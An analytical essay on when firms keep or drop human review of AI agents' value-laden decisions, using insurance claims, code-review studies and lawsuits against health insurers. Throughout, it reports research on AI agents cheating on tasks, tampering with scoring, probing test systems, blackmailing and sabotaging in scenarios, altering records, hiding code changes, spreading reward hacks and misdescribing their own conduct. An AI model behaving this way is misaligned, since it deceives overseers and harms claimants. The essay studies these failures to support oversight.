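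*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied cheating by both agents and the people who instruct them. In one set of experiments, participants rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others had a machine report for them. Of these, about 75% were honest when they specified what it should report for each roll, about 50% when they chose example data to train it, and only about 15% when they set a dial somewhere between maximizing accuracy and maximizing profit.

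The dial let people profit from cheating without spelling it out. Similarly, a manager who tells a claims agent to "reduce the loss ratio" could end up with unfair refusals without asking for them. The instruction would be partly at fault, and a reviewer who judged each decision by how well it followed that instruction would miss this.

In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a person or a language model. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and about 60% in a tax-reporting task. These were older models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3), so the percentages may not apply to current agents. The experiments also measure rule-breaking, since a die roll has one correct report and agents don't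 have to weigh competing claims to find it.

Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the percentage of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figure was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8% of runs, according to Faisal.

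An insurer choosing an agent should pay attention to differences that large, but it can't use 0.8% as the value of q. Cheating here means getting around the task, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary. An agent could do every task as instructed and still give claimants too little benefit of the doubt whenever the evidence was unclear.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on moral reasoning. It tested Anthropic's models in fictional situations where an agent could pursue its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing in 22% of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical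 reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

Another kind of training used examples in which a user facing an ethically ambiguous situation asked for advice and the AI gave a thoughtful answer. The AI itself was never tempted and took no action. This training brought misconduct close to zero, matching the best results from the temptation examples with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also did better on a broader set of automated audits.

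The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. As the last step in preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

These results are encouraging because practice at reasoning about hard cases changed what the model did in quite different situations. But the training involved moral judgment, while the tests measured misconduct. An agent doesn't need to weigh closely matched claims to decline to blackmail someone, but it might need to when deciding how long to wait for a sick claimant's paperwork. It could therefore reliably avoid blackmail and still handle the paperwork decision poorly.

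Kutasov and colleagues also found that good test scores can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations similar to the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic also describes later simulations of agents at work in which they altered records and hid a code change. An insurer should therefore estimate q from its own claims, including unusual ones, instead of relying on a published test.

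If the insurer has agents work together, the estimate should cover that too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did when the record showed that the teammate's cheat had succeeded. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

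This example also involves rule-breaking, but bad judgment might spread similarly. If claims agents learn from a shared record of past decisions, one harsh refusal could become the model for hundreds of others. The review rule would then understate the value of catching that refusal early, because L covers only one claim.

Researchers could test an agent's judgment directly by giving it real claims that the rules and facts don't settle. They could check whether its decision changes with details that shouldn't matter, such as how well the claimant writes. They could also check how often a mixed panel would overturn the decision, and whether the agent recognized that it had a choice to make. Human adjusters should take the same test. If they do no better, sending the decision to one of them adds cost and delay without making it fairer.

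### Reviewing everything, flagging or writing rules

Until such tests exist, a company has three main ways to handle value-laden decisions. A person can review everything the agent does. The agent can flag certain decisions and leave those to a person. Or the company can settle the moral questions in advance and give the agent rules to follow.

The table uses the earlier figures to compare reviewing everything with flagging for 1,000 claims, which include 20 value-laden decisions. The agent gets two of these decisions wrong, which costs $10,000 in total. With flagging, the agent flags 16 of the 20 decisions along with 49 claims without one, and an attentive person reviews those 65.

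| Arrangement | Cost of review | Losses prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything, attentive reviewer | $4,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Review everything, deferential reviewer | $4,000 | $2,000 | −$2,000 |
| Flagging, with wrong decisions as likely to be flagged as right ones | $260 | $4,800 | $4,540 |
| Flagging, with neither wrong decision flagged | $260 | $0 | −$260 |

**Reviewing everything** doesn't depend on the agent to notice anything. But 980 of the 1,000 claims contain nothing to judge, which makes it hard for reviewers to stay alert for the other 20. Reviewers might do better if they read the evidence and made their own decision before seeing the agent's. That would take longer, though, and at some point the agent would no longer save time.

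Flagging lets reviewers concentrate on the claims where their attention is useful. Reviewing every claim costs $4,000. The same money would pay for about $61 of work on each of the 65 flagged claims, enough for an adjuster to read the whole file.

In the dangerous case, shown in the last row of the table, the agent also flags 80% of value-laden decisions, but the four it misses include both of the wrong ones. This pattern is plausible because an agent that notices that a claim is morally difficult will probably handle it more carefully, so its worst decisions may be the ones it treated as routine. A company testing an agent's flags should therefore measure the percentage of wrong decisions it flags, as well as the percentage of all value-laden decisions. Too many flags would also be a problem, because reviewing them would be close to reviewing everything.

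**Writing rules**, such as treating every ambiguous leak as sudden, removes the need to review each claim and helps ensure that similar claimants get similar treatment. Spelling out the rule may also keep managers more honest, since people in the die-roll experiments cheated much less when they had to state exactly what the machine should report.

An agent that follows a bad rule makes the same mistake every time the rule applies. Suppose a rule covers 15 of the 20 value-laden decisions. Without the rule, the agent would get an average of 1.5 of these wrong, at a cost of $7,500. If the rule gives the wrong answer in three of them, following it perfectly costs $15,000.

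Agents also don't always follow rules. Köbis and colleagues added warnings to the instructions they gave language models. Ending the user's instructions with an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. Somebody therefore has to write the most effective warnings separately for each task.

Agents sometimes break even detailed rules. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks with increasingly strict instructions not to cheat. The strictest version listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under the instructions than without them. Some cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test. These were hacking tasks,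 in which looking for a way around barriers is part of the work, so an AI agent doing insurance work might obey more often.

### Moral decisions that the agent doesn't recognize

All three arrangements can miss a decision that the agent doesn't recognize as one. Suppose the agent closes a claim because a document hasn't arrived after 30 days, a deadline it chose itself. It doesn't flag the choice because it treated the deadline as an ordinary setting. The company has no rule about deadlines because nobody expected to need one. A person reviewing the claim sees an accurate note that the document is missing and approves the closure.

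A relevant rule may not be enough. An agent will apply the rule about ambiguous leaks only if it recognizes that a leak is ambiguous. If it reads the plumber's report as proof of a slow leak, it will refuse the claim and appear to have followed the policy.

Some evidence suggests that agents can misjudge their own conduct. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts any banned or out-of-scope shortcut in its cybersecurity tests as cheating. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When AISI asked models about what they had done, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged the action, they often described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

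The limits in those tests were set in advance, and an agent that overlooks such limits may be even less likely to notice a moral choice that nobody has pointed out. This is an inference, though, and a model that misjudges where a hacking exercise ends might still recognize that a claimant is ill and needs more time.

A company can choose review triggers that software can detect, so that it doesn't rely on the agent to notice which cases matter. An insurer could hold for review every claim that the agent refuses, reduces, refers for investigation or closes without payment. If that came to 150 claims in 1,000, reviewing them at $4 each would cost $600. The reviewer would see the missing-document case whether or not the agent thought it mattered, but should have to record on the form why the claim closed when it did, as well as whether the note is accurate. These triggers would miss unfairly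 generous payments, which cost each of the other customers a little.

They would also come too late for choices the agent builds into a program. Suppose an agent sets the threshold that a benefits office uses to find duplicate applications, and a bad threshold would delay 500 honest applicants at a cost of $100 each. L is $50,000 for that single decision. If the agent has a 10% chance of choosing badly and a reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing, reviewing the threshold before the program runs is worth $3,000. An office with little time for oversight should therefore start by having the agent list every threshold, deadline and default it has set, and have software search the code for any the agent left out.

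## Why firms may remove oversight anyway

In the insurance claims example, an attentive reviewer prevents $6 of losses per claim and costs $4. The $6 counts losses to everyone, including claimants who don't get money they are owed. Suppose the insurer bears only 30% of the losses, through legal costs, fines and customers who leave. The review is then worth $1.80 per claim to the insurer, so dropping it saves the insurer a net $2.20.

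| Average per claim | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of review | $4.00 | $0 |
| Losses to the insurer | $1.20 | $3.00 |
| Losses to other people | $2.80 | $7.00 |
| **Total** | **$8.00** | **$10.00** |

Dropping the review leaves everyone $2 worse off in total. The insurer has a financial reason to keep the review only if it bears at least two-thirds (4/6) of the losses.

The insurer's share also depends on the kind of mistake. If the agent wrongly pays a claim, the insurer loses the whole amount. If the agent wrongly refuses one, the insurer keeps the money unless the claimant objects, and even a successful appeal may cost it little more than the payment it already owed. An insurer that considered only its own costs would have people check the payments and leave the refusals to the agent.

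Few patients appeal when an insurer refuses to approve treatment. In 2023, private Medicare plans in the United States denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so the plans had to reverse only about one denial in ten. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the success rate doesn't show that 80% of the unappealed denials were wrong. But if a quarter of them were, that would be about 700,000, more than twice the number reversed.

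Competition adds to the pressure. A rival that skips review can charge $2.20 less per claim, and customers can compare prices much more easily than how fairly insurers treat claimants. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues more generally that as agents' work gets cheaper faster than human checking does, each firm gains by using agents it hasn't checked, while other people bear much of the risk. The paper's model is theoretical and doesn't measure how many firms remove oversight.

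### When output outruns reviewers

A firm can also lose oversight without deciding to remove it. Gan models what happens when cheap output outruns the people available to check it:

share checked = m + (1 − m) × V / (κG)

Here m is the share of checking that software can do, V is the human time available, κ is the human time needed per item and G is the number of items. The share can't exceed 100%.

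Suppose software checks 20% of the items, and people have time to check half of the rest. The share checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If the number of items doubles and the firm hires no more reviewers, people have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the share falls to 40%. Unchecked work triples, from 40 items out of 100 to 120 out of 200.

The problem is worse for work that requires moral judgment, because software can do little of the checking. If m is zero, doubling the volume cuts the share checked from 50% to 25%. The model doesn't cover how often unchecked items are wrong, or whether reviewers choose the most important ones to check.

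It also holds the number of reviewers fixed in the short run, though organizations can sometimes add more. Gan looked at ICLR, a machine-learning conference where submissions grew from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026. The conference kept reviews per paper at about four from 2021 on, partly by requiring, from 2025, that each submission have an author registered as a reviewer. The average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, though it was still longer than in 2019. An insurer can't require its claimants to review claims, so it would have to pay for more reviewers.

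Over a longer period, agents could reduce the supply of reviewers. Trainee adjusters learn to recognize bad decisions partly by handling ordinary claims. If agents take over those claims, the insurer may have fewer experienced adjusters ten years later. Gan's model predicts such a delay, because today's senior staff are already trained, but there are no data yet to test the prediction.

### A company that doubled its output

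Software development provides the best evidence of what happens to review when output grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. The average developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total output more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5-fold.

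| Share of code changes | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 code changes in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026. At the rates in the table, the number that a person reviewed rose from about 89 to 211, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. Reviewers did not keep up with the increase, and they also approved many more changes without comment.

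The drop wasn't limited to code written by AI. Once He and colleagues accounted for the author, month and size of a change, changes labeled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality didn't collapse. He and colleagues warn that reversals miss many defects and outages, as well as hard-to-maintain code. Reversals are an even weaker test of moral judgment, because nobody has a technical reason to reverse an unfair threshold that works as its author intended.

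Studies of public code also find little human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the AI-generated changes it studied on GitHub got no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI were also closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members, although they presumably knew the code less well.

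GitHub includes many small projects where nobody else is available to review a change, so these results may not apply to companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public projects run by AI developers and other organizations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

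Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that developers may turn to AI reviewers because they can't keep up, though the paper's survey data can't establish the cause. Using AI for review doesn't necessarily remove human judgment. In the survey, 79% of developers used AI to understand a change or guide their own review, while no more than 23% let it write review comments on its own.

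### Signs that companies are becoming more cautious

Companies don't always give in to this pressure. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on two surveys in which the news site VentureBeat asked whether companies let agents change live software after automated tests alone, without human review. Among respondents whose organizations used autonomous agents, the share that allowed this or were building toward it fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

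The 56% combines the 32% of organizations that already allowed unreviewed changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, with the 24% that were still working toward it. So most organizations in the full sample had not yet removed human review, even for low-risk changes.

The fall is hard to interpret. About 118 of the August survey's 140 respondents worked at organizations with autonomous agents, and even a random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and each survey used a separate group. August's group included more people with the final say on AI purchases, although the share fell even further among them, from 88% to 61%. So many companies are unlikely to have changed their policies in a month. The question was also about software changes, so the answers may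 not apply to decisions about claims or benefits.

Past failures could explain some of the caution. Of the August respondents whose organizations test AI before release, 61% reported that at least once in the past year, an agent or AI feature passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers. The survey doesn't show whether those failures made respondents more cautious.

AI developers sometimes hold back too. OpenAI shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the Wall Street Journal said the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI gave up an early release in a very competitive market, though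 it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The decision is weaker evidence about day-to-day oversight. A developer can test a model once and spread the cost over millions of users, whereas an insurer pays a reviewer for every claim. A dangerous model can also damage its developer's reputation all at once, while an insurer's unfair refusals affect one claimant at a time.

### Automated insurance denials

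Two lawsuits against US health insurers show how hard it can be to establish whether a person really reviewed a decision. Both involve software much simpler than an AI agent.

In 2022, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation for Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had fractured his leg and ankle. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died, according to Potter, a critic of the insurance industry. Lokken's estate is now the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients will need care by comparing them with past patients.

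In a joint filing, the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth made its nurses and doctors follow the program's estimates exactly, whatever the patient's circumstances. UnitedHealth denies this and says physician medical directors made the decisions.

The court has not yet decided who is right. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how the program works, staff incentives and the company's oversight of the program. The order also cites a 2024 Senate report that found the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled since 2019, when it began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the subsidiary that built the program. The timing doesn't prove that the program caused the increase, and the judge accepted that UnitedHealth doesn't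 use it at inpatient rehabilitation centers or long-term acute care hospitals, both of which provide such care.

Social media posts about the case often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter traces this figure to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Even if both numbers are correct, only about two in every 1,000 denials were appealed, so the 90% figure doesn't measure the error rate for all denials.

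The other case is about PxDx, a program that Cigna uses to compare procedures with diagnoses. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 requests would take 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) describes the allegation that people could work this fast only by confirming the algorithm's decisions in bulk.

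Cigna disputes this account. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*, the company called the news report behind the lawsuits "misleading and inflammatory" and said the plaintiffs misunderstood how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it.

The court has so far ruled on whether the case can continue. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge found no genuine dispute that PxDx had played no part in the denials of claims from three of the six plaintiffs. Cigna's evidence was that it sends a separate letter whenever it denies a claim through PxDx, and those three had no such letter. The plaintiffs argued that Cigna often fails to disclose its use of the program, but offered no evidence. Patients who don't know how an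 insurer reached a decision will struggle to prove that nobody reviewed it.

Neither case is close to a verdict. The Minnesota court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) sets a trial-ready date of December 2027 for the UnitedHealth case, more than five years after Lokken's injury. The Cigna case had two named plaintiffs left by August 2026, when the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) showed that both sides were still questioning witnesses.

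### Law, liability and insurance

Liability can give firms a reason to keep reviewers by making the firms bear more of the losses they cause. In the claims example, reviewing 1,000 claims costs $4,000 and prevents an average of 1.2 wrong decisions, or about $3,300 per wrong decision prevented. The review pays for itself if the insurer expects each wrong decision to cost it at least that much.

But if claimants overturn only a tenth of wrong refusals, the insurer would need to face a penalty of about $33,000 for each one overturned, on top of the payment it owed. The penalty would have to be even higher to offset the money the insurer keeps from the nine in ten that are not overturned.

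Courts can sometimes award more than the original claim if an insurer acted in bad faith. In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, lawyers from Cohen Ziffer argue that software designed to optimize payouts could strengthen bad-faith cases. They advise policyholders to ask for its training data. This is advice for people suing insurers, and courts may not accept the argument.

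An insurer can also take on a duty of human review by promising it. Federal law blocked several of the claims against UnitedHealth, but the contract claims survived because its plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. A firm may be able to end this protection by removing the promise from its next contract.

Laws that require a human decision are harder to avoid. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case cite a California statute that they say requires a licensed physician with relevant expertise to make any denial based on medical necessity. California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, also bars AI software from denying care on that basis by itself.

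The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers more kinds of decision. Since 2018 it has restricted decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows exceptions, including some based on contracts or consent, in which the person affected can ask for human intervention. Because the restriction applies only to solely automated decisions, firms have a reason to add a person who approves everything. European data-protection authorities have said that token involvement doesn't count as human involvement, but someone still has to find out whether the reviewer had the time and authority to disagree.

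A firm's liability insurer could help enforce review by charging more when nobody checks an agent's decisions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that companies will compete by guaranteeing their agents' results and paying for failures. But the largest firms may not need outside insurance. In the joint filing, UnitedHealth said it expected to pay any judgment through self-insurance, so no outside insurer would have a financial reason to demand closer review.

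Public objections to AI in certain occupations might also persuade a company to keep people in those jobs. But customers usually can't see whether a reviewer spent five minutes on a decision or one second, so they may reward companies for the appearance of human review.

### Calling a moral decision technical

If the law or public opinion requires human review only for moral decisions, firms have a reason to describe those decisions as technical. The two sides in the Cigna case describe the company's program differently. Cigna says it uses technology to verify the coding on standard, low-cost procedures, according to MDedge, whereas the plaintiffs say the program decided whether their treatment was medically necessary. Mondaq's *Federal court refuses to dismiss challenge to plan administrators use* explains that Cigna also argued its plan terms gave it discretion to use an algorithm to decide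 medical necessity.

Both descriptions could be partly right. Checking whether a diagnosis appears on a list of approved reasons for a test is technical work. Drawing up the list may take moral judgment, because a short list saves the plan money but may exclude patients with unusual symptoms. Once someone has made that choice openly, applying the list to each claim is compliance. The technical label misleads if nobody considered the excluded patients, or if doctors never look at cases that don't fit the list.

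Performance targets can also lead employees to treat a prediction as a decision. Potter describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days that nH Predict projected. For a patient with a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. The target may have applied to averages, which would leave more room for exceptions. But an employee who risks discipline for missing it has a strong reason to follow the estimate, even if a doctor signs every denial.

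An official estimate of the moral-judgment share could make relabeling easier. Suppose a government agency reports that 3% of insurance claims work requires moral judgment. An insurer could cite that figure as a reason to stop reviewing its agent, even if that agent handles mostly disputed claims. The 3% would be an average across many companies, and it wouldn't account for how much harm mistakes cause.

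If the figure were used as a legal threshold, companies could also avoid review by changing how they count steps. Suppose a law requires human review whenever more than 10% of an agent's steps involve a value-laden decision. An agent that makes two such decisions in 15 steps is over the limit, at 13%. If the company starts logging every database lookup as a separate step, the same job has two in 40, or 5%, and no longer needs review. He et al. give a similar warning about productivity targets, which can stop measuring what they were meant to measure.

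An official list of decisions that count as moral judgment would be harder to manipulate than an official percentage. The list could include refusing a claim because of doubtful evidence, or setting a deadline after which claimants lose money, whatever a company calls these decisions. Agency inspectors could then label a random sample of the agent's decisions without seeing the company's labels. If the company had called 50 decisions technical and the inspectors disagreed about 20 of them, the agency would have evidence of relabeling that an overall percentage would not provide.

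The list would need regular updates. Companies that sell or use agents would probably lobby to keep it short, so claimants and the people who handle their complaints should help write it.

### When less oversight is better

Removing a reviewer can be a responsible choice. In the example, reviewing every claim saves $2 per claim after costs, so the review does more harm than good if waiting for it costs the average claimant more than $2. Someone with a flooded kitchen could easily lose that much in a day. Delay matters less if a person checks only the refusals.

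Reviewers also make mistakes. Gan compared the average review scores of ICLR papers with their later citation counts. The rank correlation was about 0.55 for papers from 2019 to 2023 and below 0.4 for papers from 2024 and 2025, which had had less time to collect citations. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but even three or four specialists reading the same paper predicted them only moderately well, so one adjuster hurrying through a file may not do better.

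The Medicare appeals also suggest that restoring the old process would not guarantee fair decisions. Most of the appeals succeeded, and they covered denials of every kind, including those that people made without an algorithm.

Companies also use agents because they can work without constant supervision. In *Reckoning with AI Agents*, Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert summarize a 2025 symposium at Oxford where panelists noted that strictly requiring human involvement often defeats the purpose of using an agent. Participants also worried that competition was leading technology companies to release some agents too quickly to secure them. A company can make both mistakes by supervising its safest agents too closely and releasing its riskiest ones too soon.

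A doctor's 1.2-second review of an insurance claim probably protects nobody, and it may discourage people from appealing because they think a doctor has already considered their case. Dropping the review would at least make it clear that software made the decision. The insurer could then spend the savings on helping claimants appeal refusals, but it may not do so without a law or the threat of a lawsuit.
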